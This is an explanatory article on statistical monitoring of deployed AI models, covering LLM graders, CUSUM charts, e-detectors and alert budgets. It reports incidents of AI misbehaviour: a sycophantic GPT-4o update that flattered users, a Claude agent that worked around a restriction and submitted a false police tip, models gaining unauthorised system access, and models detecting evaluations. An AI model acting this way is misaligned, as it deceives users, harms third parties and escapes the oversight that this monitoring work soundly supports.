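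When a system looks up documents before it writes, Naveed and colleagues advise measuring the search and the writing separately. A wrong letter might come from retrieving the wrong patient record or from misreading the right one, and each fault needs a different repair. Their review also found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from practitioners' publications and vendors' claims, so little independent research shows which of these statistics detect faults soonest.

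### Splitting the counts

Each statistic is more useful when the team splits it by language, task type, customer and model version. Suppose the letter model normally refuses 1% of requests, or 200 a week. The small clinic then adds a sentence to its template that the model mistakes for a request for medical advice, and refusals there rise from 4 a week to 16. That is a rise of six standard errors for the clinic, but it brings the network's total only to 212, which is within one standard error (14) of normal.

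Splitting a statistic by task type works like case-mix adjustment and can show that a rise is harmless. Suppose the model refuses to write 5.5% of letters about flagged scans and 0.5% of the others. If the flag rate goes from 10% to 13%, refusals rise from 200 to 230 a week even though the letter model hasn't changed.

The cleanest way to compare model versions is to send a random tenth of the letters to the new version for a week. Both versions then get the same mix of patients on average, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the version.

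Statistics need to be split by customer because a mistake in a safeguard could ruin the service for a few customers without visibly changing the overall figures. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an estimate that a new safeguard against using Claude to develop competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests.

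### Using another model as the grader

None of these counts shows whether a letter is correct. Clinicians can read a few hundred letters a week, and a second language model, the grader, can read them all. The hospital gives the grader each letter with the radiologist's findings or the X-ray model's result, and asks it a specific question, such as whether the letter contradicts them.

To check the grader, clinicians label a random sample of letters without seeing its verdicts, and the team uses their labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Two clinicians should label some of the same letters. If they often disagree, the question is probably too vague for the grader as well.

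How often the grader agrees with the clinicians is a misleading measure when faults are rare, just as accuracy is for the X-ray model. If 0.5% of letters are faulty, a grader that passes every letter agrees with the clinicians 99.5% of the time. A grader that catches 90% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones agrees only 95% of the time.

Graders can also be badly biased when faults are common. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) tested a grader on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had judged the assistant's behaviour risky in 52.5% of them, but the grader rated 65.5% as risky. Confidence intervals based on the grader alone contained the true rate far less often than they should have. The grader's verdicts still correlated with the experts' (0.59), so the prediction-powered estimate could usefully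 combine them with a few expert labels.

### When false flags outnumber the faults

Suppose 100 of the week's 20,000 letters (0.5%) contain a serious error, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Faulty letters | Sound letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 90 | 995 | 1,085 |
| Grader passes | 10 | 18,905 | 18,915 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

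The grader flags 5.4% of letters, nearly eleven times the true fault rate, and only one flag in twelve is right. If p is the true fault rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then:

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The team can rearrange this to find the fault rate:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (5.425% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 0.5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

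The correction works only if the team knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If it estimates that rate from 500 sound letters, the standard error is about one percentage point. This gives the corrected fault rate a standard error of 1.1 points, more than twice the fault rate itself. Estimating the false-positive rate at 5.5% instead of 5% would make the corrected fault rate negative. Clinicians would have to label about 65,000 sound letters to reduce the corrected rate's standard error to 0.1 points.

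Having clinicians read a sample of the letters that the grader flags takes much less work. A random 300 of the 1,085 flagged letters would contain about 25 real faults, which gives an estimate of 90 faulty letters among those flagged, with a standard error of about 15. A random 500 letters from the whole week would contain only two or three faults. The estimate for the week would average 100 faulty letters, but with a standard error of 63. Prediction-powered estimation would reduce that error only to 61, because this grader's verdicts are weakly correlated with the truth.

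As with the X-rays, the hospital also needs a random sample of the letters the grader passed, perhaps 200 a week. A normal week's sample would have only about a one in ten chance of containing a missed fault, so several faults in one sample would suggest a new kind of error that the grader can't recognise.

Without human checks, the grader's weekly total is a weak alarm. If the number of faulty letters doubled to 200, the total would rise from 1,085 to 1,170, which is 2.7 standard errors. At the clinic, the expected number of flags would rise from 22 to 23, too small a change for anyone to notice. Graders can also score an agent's work after every action. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into an anytime-valid alarm, which limits the chance of wrongly stopping a successful run however many actions the agent takes.

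### Graders that treat groups differently, or change

Merad and colleagues note that a grader's quality can vary with the language, the type of question and the group of users. For example, a grader that is reliable on arithmetic may be less reliable on code. Differences in the grader's errors can then be mistaken for differences in the service.

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 4% of fault-free English letters and 12% of fault-free Spanish ones, which still averages 5% across the network. If 0.5% of the letters in each language are faulty, the grader flags 4.4% of all English letters and 12.4% of all Spanish ones. The Spanish service then appears nearly three times as bad as the English one, even though both produce faulty letters at the same rate.

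The error can also hide a real gap. If the grader catches 90% of faults in English but only 45% in Spanish, Spanish letters could have twice as many faults per thousand letters and still produce the same number of correct flags. The hospital therefore needs a human-labelled sample in each language and shouldn't apply a correction based on English letters to Spanish ones.

Changing the grader has a similar effect over time. Suppose its supplier releases a version that wrongly flags 3% of sound letters instead of 5%. Weekly flags fall from 1,085 to 687, so the letters appear to have improved by more than a third. If the letter model also changed that week, faulty letters could rise from 100 to about 550 while the total number of flags stayed the same.

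To avoid this, the team can keep the grader's version and instructions fixed and log both with every verdict. Before switching graders, the team should run the old and new ones on the same stored letters and have clinicians read a sample of the letters on which the graders disagree. It should then set a separate baseline for the new grader.

### Faults that spread unevenly at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault began on 5 August, when the company started sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread work across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

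Two more faults followed changes on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made a program drop the most probable next word. The symptoms differed between models and types of hardware, so the complaints looked like random variation.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and initial releases to small groups. These did not capture the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company began investigating only late in the month, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect the increase with a change made that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations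 that users had not reported.

The first fault would have been hard to detect from an overall quality score. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, but 15% are bad when the request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises only from 5% to 5.08%, about half a standard error in a sample of 20,000 answers. If the team split the same sample by request length and server type, it would find 24 bad answers among the 160 misrouted requests instead of the expected 8, a difference of nearly six standard errors.

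Results measured by user can also differ from results measured by request. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got much worse service than average.

Anthropic reversed or corrected the faults on its own service during September. It added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and build better tools for investigating complaints. If continuous tests use fixed questions, a change in the users can't affect the results. But Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so such tests may not fully represent ordinary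 use.

### A fault OpenAI was not measuring

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results.

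The user ratings were a poor check partly because OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it trained the update on. A model that learns to please users will tend to get good ratings, so high ratings are weak evidence that its answers are good for them. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

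OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. OpenAI also said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when ratings were good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first.

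OpenAI reacted within days, while Anthropic took weeks to trace its faults. OpenAI's task was probably easier because one recent update had changed the model's manner for many people at once. Neither company reports the weekly rate of complaints or thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't work out what threshold would have raised an alert sooner.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An agent can also cause a problem that wouldn't appear as an error in any of the usual statistics. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.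 They then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Most of the delay seems to have been in detection. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months after the model sent the tip. *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (One News Page, 2026) reports that the authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

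Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists the wrongful submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune, the company attributed most of them to the model working around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given, and is changing its training to make this less likely.

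A successfully submitted form produces no tool error, and a monitor could even count it as a completed task. It would help to count, for each task, the actions that change something outside the organisation, such as sending a form or an email. A task that should only involve reading web pages normally has none, so a single submission would justify an alert.

### Figures from large-scale reviews

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for more serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other activity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious.

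An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it didn't include a set of tests with internet access. A monitor can't find faults in cases it never receives, so a team should also track what share of all cases its monitor covers.

Even the larger search leaves some uncertainty about the 472 million transcripts that the first scan didn't flag. If people read a random 3,000 of them and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.1%, so up to about 472,000 of the transcripts could still contain incidents. Random audits work for common faults, but they can't show that something very rare is absent.

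*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on another model, Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. If the first figure counts everything the monitor flagged, the monitor wrongly flags at most about one in 10,000 acceptable outputs, far better than the 5% in the letter example. But the figure doesn't show how many cases the monitor misses. If it catches only one case in ten, the true rate could be close to 0.1%.

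## Setting a threshold for a statistic that is checked repeatedly

A team that computes one of these statistics every week has to decide which values someone should investigate. It helps to decide separately how large a change would matter (the tolerance) and how sure the team wants to be that a change is real before it interrupts anyone. The people responsible for the model can set the tolerance before they see any data. How sure the team should be depends on how much work a false alarm causes and how much harm a late alert allows.

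Many teams try to settle both with one significance test. As with the flag rate, this works badly when the sample is large. Radiologists read 104,000 flagged scans a year, so a rise in the share of false flags from 28% to 28.5% would be 3.6 standard errors but only ten more false flags a week.

The audit of unflagged scans has the opposite problem. Suppose the hospital will tolerate a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, but no more. At 85%, the model misses 80 more patients a week, but the audit finds on average only 6.6 misses instead of 4.4, a difference that chance often produces. If there are too many false alerts, the hospital should require more evidence, by auditing more scans or waiting longer. Tolerating a larger fall would also reduce false alerts, but the hospital would have to accept more missed patients.

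Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, build the tolerance into the test itself. They use "risk" for the average loss per case, such as the error rate, and test whether

risk in use > baseline risk + tolerance

One test of this method used a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points and several kinds of damage to the images. Moving the digits sideways was the only change that consistently pushed the error rate past the limit, although it looks the mildest to the human eye.

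### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is an estimate. Thirteen weeks of audits contain about 57 misses, so their average of 4.4 a week has a standard error of about 0.6. One way to allow for this uncertainty is to set the alert limit above the highest plausible baseline risk. In an example from *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library MAPIE, that upper bound is an error rate of 8.0%, and the alert limit is five points higher, at 13.0%.

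The baseline can shift with the seasons even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose 10% of winter scans show disease instead of 8%, and the model still catches 90% of cases. The model then misses 200 patients a week instead of 160, and the audit finds 5.7 misses on average. A limit that gives one false alarm every 175 weeks at the usual rate would give one about every 33 weeks at the winter rate.

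The hospital can correct for this because it knows the number of true flags each week. At 90% sensitivity, the model misses one patient for every nine it catches, so a week with 1,800 true flags should have 200 misses. If sensitivity falls, the number of true flags falls too, which lowers the expected number of misses and makes the excess slightly easier to see. If a statistic can't be predicted from a known count in this way, the team can compare each week with the same weeks of earlier years. However, a single past winter is a weak baseline because it may have been unusual.

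A rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous three months, adjusts automatically to seasonal changes, but it also adjusts to a slow decline and can hide it. Suppose sensitivity starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point a month. Each month is two points below the average of the previous three, so a check with a five-point tolerance never produces an alert. After ten months, sensitivity is 80% and the model misses twice as many patients as it did at the start. A fixed baseline of 90% would produce an alert in the sixth month, when the fall first exceeds five points.

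A rolling comparison is still useful for detecting sudden changes, but the team should also keep a fixed one. It should change the fixed baseline only deliberately, for example after approving a new version of the model, and keep the old figures. Otherwise, a series of small, reasonable updates can have the same effect as a rolling baseline.

### A control chart for weekly misses

The simplest control chart plots a statistic over time against a fixed limit. For the audit, the team plots the number of misses found each week and sends an alert when that number reaches the limit.

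If the misses are independent and average 4.4 a week, the chance of finding exactly x of them is close to the Poisson probability:

P(x) = e^(−4.4) × 4.4^x / x!

These probabilities for 11 or more misses add up to 0.57%. The average run length, the mean number of checks until an alert, is therefore 1/0.0057, or about 175 weekly checks. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the audit finds 8.8 misses on average, the chance of 11 or more rises to 27%, and the mean delay before an alert is 3.7 weeks.

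| Alert at | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to an alert at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more misses | 28 | 1.9 |
| 10 or more | 67 | 2.6 |
| 11 or more | 175 | 3.7 |
| 12 or more | about 500 | 5.6 |

At 80% sensitivity, the model misses 160 more patients a week than usual. Raising the limit from 11 to 12 would therefore lead to about 300 more missed patients each time such a fault occurred, and would prevent about one false alarm every five years. For a single chart, the lower limit seems better.

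The hospital set the limit at 11 misses in the audit because lower counts are too common by chance. Eleven misses correspond to an estimated sensitivity of about 78%, but the limit doesn't mean the hospital considers 79% acceptable.

Even with an average run length of 175 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is 26%. The run length also depends on an accurate baseline. If the true average is 5.0 misses a week instead of 4.4, which is within the uncertainty of a 13-week baseline, a false alarm comes about every 73 weeks on average. Extra week-to-week variation, such as Kelly and colleagues saw in breast screening, would shorten the interval further.

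### Adding up small excesses

The weekly chart ignores everything before the current week. Five weeks with eight or nine misses each would be very unlikely at the usual rate, but none of them would reach the limit of 11. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead:

score this week = max(0, score last week + misses − k)

The team sends an alert when the score reaches a limit h. The allowance k lies between the usual count and the count that the team wants to detect, so the score tends to fall back to zero in normal weeks and climb after a fault. With k = 6 and h = 7, five weeks might go like this:

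| Week | Misses found | Misses − 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | +3 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 8 (alert) |

The value of k comes from a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation fits the data than another. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the general form of the CUSUM, in which M is the evidence for a change:

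M this week = (likelihood ratio for this week's data) × max(M last week, 1)

For Poisson counts, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between averages of 8.8 and 4.4 is 0.69 × (misses − 6.35). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and dividing by 0.69 gives a running score with an allowance of 6.35, which the example rounds to 6. Taking the maximum with 1 becomes taking the maximum with 0, which resets any negative score to zero. This keeps a long run of good weeks from lowering the score so far that a later fault takes longer to detect.

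Working out the expected time to an alert from each possible score gives the exact average run lengths for independent Poisson counts.

| Sensitivity | Average misses found | Weeks to an alert, 11 or more in one week | Weeks to an alert, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no fault) | 4.4 | 175 | about 260 |
| 85% | 6.6 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and detects both faults sooner. The gain is largest for the smaller fault, where detection five weeks sooner means about 400 fewer missed patients. The gain disappears for very large faults. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the audit would find about 21 misses, and either chart would almost always raise an alert in the first week.

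Shin and colleagues note that the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length, if the team knows the distribution of the data both before and after the fault. A hospital rarely knows the distribution after the fault. The chart above suits a fall in sensitivity to 80%. It still does well at 85%, but it could take a long time to detect a much smaller fall. The CUSUM also has no tolerance, so it will usually raise an alert within a few months at 85% sensitivity, even though the hospital had decided to accept that level.

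English hospital surveillance uses CUSUM charts too, and the charts that Luis and colleagues ran on chest X-ray tools keep a similar running score.

### Why repeated ordinary tests end in a false alarm

Both charts will eventually raise a false alarm, as will any ordinary test repeated for long enough. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

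Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm even when each check uses all the data so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of yes-or-no outcomes with a true average of 60%. As each sequence grew to 1,000 outcomes, they recalculated a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. With one check per sequence, the bound was wrong about that often, but with repeated checks, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. The average of all the data gets closer to the true value over time, but its distance from that value, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and will eventually pass any fixed limit.

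A team could divide its error allowance among the checks. For a total of 10%, it might allow 5% for the first check, 2.5% for the second and so on. But the tenth check would have an allowance of only about 0.01%, so only very strong evidence would raise an alert. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest a slower schedule, which leaves about 0.06% for the tenth check, but they found that such corrections still lose a lot of statistical power. The corrections treat the checks as separate tests, even though each one reuses most of the data from the one before.

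### A rule that allows constant checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas's solution is an anytime-valid test, with a limit δ on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It uses two bounds. U is an upper bound on the baseline risk, and the team calculates it once, with a chance of at most δ₁ that the true value is higher. Lₜ is a lower bound on the average risk over the first t checks. The team recalculates it at every check, and the chance that it is ever above the true average is at most δ₂. The rule is to send an alert as soon as

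Lₜ > U + tolerance

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Suppose the average risk so far has never exceeded the baseline risk plus the tolerance, so that any alert would be false. If both bounds are correct, then at every check

Lₜ ≤ average risk so far ≤ baseline risk + tolerance ≤ U + tolerance

and the rule gives no alert. A false alarm can therefore happen only if one of the bounds is wrong, and the chance of that is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The team chooses the two so that they add up to δ. The argument places no limit on how the data may shift, and labels may arrive late or in batches. It does require a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for an error.

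U is an ordinary upper bound on the baseline error rate. With 1,000 baseline cases and δ₁ = 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/0.025) / 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points, to the observed error rate. Bounds that use the variance in the data are tighter, and in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation they added about 2.5 points.

Lₜ is harder, because it has to hold at every check at once. One way to build it is through betting, which Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use directly as an alarm. A bettor starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that the risk is above some limit ε. After each case with loss z, the fortune becomes

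new fortune = old fortune × (1 + λ(z − ε))

where the bettor chooses the stake λ before seeing the case. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 10% and the stake is 2. An error then multiplies the fortune by 2.8, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. According to Ville's inequality, such a fortune has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alert at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. If the true error rate is 30%, the fortune typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases.

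To get a lower bound, the team runs one bet against each possible value of the risk and discards every value whose bet has reached 1/δ₂. The lowest remaining value is the bound. This bound assumes the risk stays constant, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different one when the risk may drift.

### Adding automatic labels

The rule needs true labels, which are scarce. Zhang and colleagues replace the average of the human labels with the prediction-powered estimate, which uses a few human labels to correct many automatic ones. The guarantee holds even if the automatic labels are poor, provided the team uses only earlier data to set those labels' weight for each check.

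Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with one human label and 15 automatic ones at each step. From step 200 they added questions that the model couldn't answer. The true risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm went off at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the version that used only human labels.

Most of that gain depended on how good the labeller was and how much weight its labels were given. With the weakest of five labelling models, the alarm came at step 509 on average when the method adjusted the weight as it ran, and at step 528 when the weight was fixed, which is hardly better than using no automatic labels. With GPT-4.1, the strongest, the averages were steps 450 and 461. Automatic labels can even delay the alarm, because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and this wider range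 loosens the bound. The labels speed up the alarm only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for the looser bound.

These delays are long even though the default setting allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer.

GLIDE, the software library by Merad and colleagues, applies the same idea to batches, such as a week of cases. It estimates the risk in each batch, averages the estimates, and subtracts a margin. If V is the sum of the squared standard errors of the t batches so far, the bound is

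Lₜ = average − √[ 2(Vη² + 1) / (t²η²) × ln(1 + √(Vη² + 1) / 2δ) ]

The setting η determines when the bound is tightest, and the team chooses it by naming a target batch. With δ = 5%, the margin at its tightest is about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary one-sided test at 5%. Being able to check at any time therefore requires nearly three times as much data, even with the best choice of η. GLIDE compares the bound with a limit that the user sets in advance, so the user has to allow for uncertainty in the baseline when setting that limit.

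Merad and colleagues tested the library on simulated streams of 50 batches, each with 500 cases and 50 human labels. In 250 streams with no fault, a naive method that calculated a new confidence interval for each batch exceeded its error limit before the 50 batches were over, while GLIDE's two monitors stayed below it throughout. When they added a sudden fault, the monitor with automatic labels detected it sooner and more often than the one that used only human labels.

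GLIDE's guarantee is approximate because it assumes that each batch's estimate roughly follows a normal distribution. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per batch. The X-ray audit has 500, but the approximation would still be rough because only four or five of them are misses. Suppose the approximation holds anyway, the hospital sets the limit at 85% sensitivity, and the model's sensitivity is 80% from the first week. The audit then averages 8.8 misses, compared with a limit of 6.6, and the bound passes the limit after about 14 weeks.

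### How a good record can hide a new fault

Fourteen weeks is the favourable case, because the fault was there from the start. The rule tests the average risk since monitoring began, so every good week before a fault lowers that average and makes the fault harder to detect.

Suppose the share of flags that are false rises from 28% to 38% after 100 good weeks, and the tolerance is two points. After m bad weeks, the average has risen by

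10 × m / (100 + m) percentage points

This exceeds 2 only when m is greater than 25. By then the radiologists have read 5,000 extra false flags. After 200 good weeks, the wait would be more than 50 weeks. The calculation assumes that the team knows the true rate every week, so labelling more cases would not bring the alert forward.

The delay is longer when the fault is closer to the tolerance. Suppose sensitivity falls to 80% after 100 good weeks and the limit is 85%. The average number of audited misses then has to rise from 4.4 to 6.6, and the new rate is only 8.8, so this takes more than another 100 weeks. In that time the model misses about 16,000 patients it would normally have caught. The delay in Zhang and colleagues' language-model test partly has the same cause, since the hard questions began 80 steps before the risk passed the limit.

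The mathematics is correct, because the average risk is within the tolerance for all that time and an alert would be false by the rule's definition. But almost every hospital wants to know whether the model works now, rather than how it has performed on average since the hospital bought it.

The test by Timans and colleagues uses a better definition of a false alert, counting an alert as false only if the risk has stayed within the limit at every step. However, a run of good results can delay its alerts. In the betting example above, the fortune shrinks to about 0.00006 during a typical 100 cases with a 10% error rate. If the error rate then rises to 30%, the fortune takes about 84 cases to reach 20, compared with 20 cases from a fresh start. A bettor who stakes less while results are good loses less, but also gains more slowly when a fault begins.

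### Restarting the evidence

Merad and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest averaging over a trailing window. With a ten-week window, the average rise in false flags would pass two points in its third week, ignoring noise. But ten weeks contain much less data than a hundred. A moving window also amounts to a new test each week, so the guarantee about ever raising a false alarm no longer applies automatically.

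A team could instead restart the test every quarter. At most 12 good weeks would then come before a fault in the same quarter, and the rise would pass two points in its fourth week. If a fault began near the end of a quarter, the next test would start with only bad weeks. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With four tests a year at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to about 19%.

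Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough version, which starts a new test at every check and sends an alert when any test detects a fault. One of these tests always starts when the fault does, so it excludes earlier successes that could hide the fault. The guarantee is weaker, because it ensures only an average run length (the average number of checks before a false alarm) of at least 1/δ, rather than a chance of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm. With δ = 5% and weekly checks, the guaranteed average is only 20 weeks, so a hospital that wants 175 weeks needs a δ of about 0.6%.

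Shin and colleagues combine the separate tests into a single number, which they call an e-detector. In betting terms, a new bettor arrives at each check with a fortune of 1, and the team follows either the sum of all the fortunes or the largest one:

sum this week = multiplier × (sum last week + 1)

largest this week = multiplier × max(largest last week, 1)

The first line is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, and the second is the CUSUM again, with a betting multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. If nothing is wrong, each bettor's expected fortune is at most 1, so the expected sum after t weeks is at most t. The sum must reach 175 to trigger an alert, so the average time to a false alert is at least 175 weeks. The same limit works for the largest fortune, because it is never greater than the sum. With equal limits, the sum therefore gives an alert at least as soon as the largest fortune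 does. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the team doesn't know the normal data well enough to calculate a lower limit for the CUSUM.

Unlike the classic CUSUM, this method doesn't need a known, stable distribution for its guarantee to hold. The expected number of misses can rise and fall with the seasons, as long as it stays within the limit. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this by looking for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using the points difference in each game. They assumed only that the average difference was at first no better than −1 and that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. The detector, set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, signalled a change during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

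Each basic e-detector also needs only a constant amount of memory, like the classic CUSUM, according to the survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). A team that doesn't know how large a fault to expect can average several detectors with different stakes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) instead uses confidence bounds computed backward from the present. Its expected detection delay also gets shorter as the harm increases.

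### What each guarantee costs in delay

A monitor can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. Suppose a monitor tosses a coin in its first week and sends an alert immediately if it lands heads, or in week 349 if it lands tails. Its average run length is 175 weeks, but it has a 50% chance of a false alarm in the first week. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an e-detector with a limit of b has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm in the first t checks. For b = 175 and weekly checks, that is at most 2.3% in the first four weeks and 30% in the first year. A team can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving later bettors smaller starting fortunes, but Shin and colleagues point out that the delay in detecting a change then grows the longer the system has been running.

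The delay after a fault is roughly the logarithm of the limit divided by the average weekly growth in the logarithm of the fortune. Cao proves that no method with such control over early false alarms can do much better. For the audit, with a limit of 85% sensitivity and a fall to 80%, the growth is

8.8 × ln(8.8 / 6.6) − (8.8 − 6.6) = 0.33 a week

The logarithm of 175 is 5.2, so the delay is about 16 weeks. The table compares the rules for the same fall after 100 good weeks.

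| Rule | Protection against false alarms | Weeks to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more misses in one week | One in 175 weeks on average, if 4.4 is the right baseline | 3.7 |
| CUSUM with k = 6 and h = 7 | One in about 260 weeks on average, on the same condition | 3.1 |
| Average since the start, limit 85% | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | More than 100 |
| E-detector, limit 85% | At least 175 weeks on average while sensitivity is 85% or better | About 16 |

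Most of the difference between the CUSUM and the e-detector comes from the tolerance. If the hospital set the e-detector's limit at 90% sensitivity, with no tolerance, the weekly growth would be 1.7 and the delay about three weeks. When the true sensitivity is 80%, showing that it is below 85% takes much more data than showing that it is no longer 90%.

For the weekly audit, the CUSUM seems the better choice, because an alert leads only to a closer look and the hospital would rather be alerted to a tolerable fall than wait 16 weeks for proof of an intolerable one. The e-detector is a better fit when an alert has serious consequences, such as switching the model off, or when the normal rate varies too much for a fixed baseline. The hospital can also shorten the delay by auditing more scans. If radiologists audited 2,000 unflagged scans a week instead of 500, the evidence would grow four times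 as fast, and the e-detector would need about four weeks.

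## Keeping the total number of alerts within what people can investigate

The hospital will want many charts besides the audit chart. Suppose it tracks four statistics (the flag rate, the average score, precision and audited misses) weekly in each of 12 groups of patients. That makes 12 × 4 × 52 = 2,496 checks a year. If nothing real changes and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital gets about 125 false alarms a year. If it sets the limit at three standard errors instead of about two, the chance falls to 0.27% and it gets about seven.

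Now suppose ten real faults occur in a year. The 5% threshold catches eight of them and the 0.27% threshold catches six.

| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms a year | Faults caught | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 | 8 of 10 | 6% |
| 0.27% | 6.7 | 6 of 10 | 47% |

Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, investigators would look into about 17 alerts for each fault they found, compared with about two at a rate of 0.27%.

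The stricter threshold misses two more faults. If one of them were like the clinic's scanner fault and ran for half a year, about 330 more patients would go home with undetected disease. The stricter threshold also catches the other faults later. For the clinic's weekly flags, a threshold of two standard errors is a fall of 12 and a threshold of three is a fall of 18, so the average delay rises from 1.6 weeks to 5.7.

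Alert precision depends on how common faults are as well as on the threshold. If the network had only two faults a year and the 0.27% threshold caught one, the same monitor's alert precision would be 13%.

### Evidence on alarm fatigue

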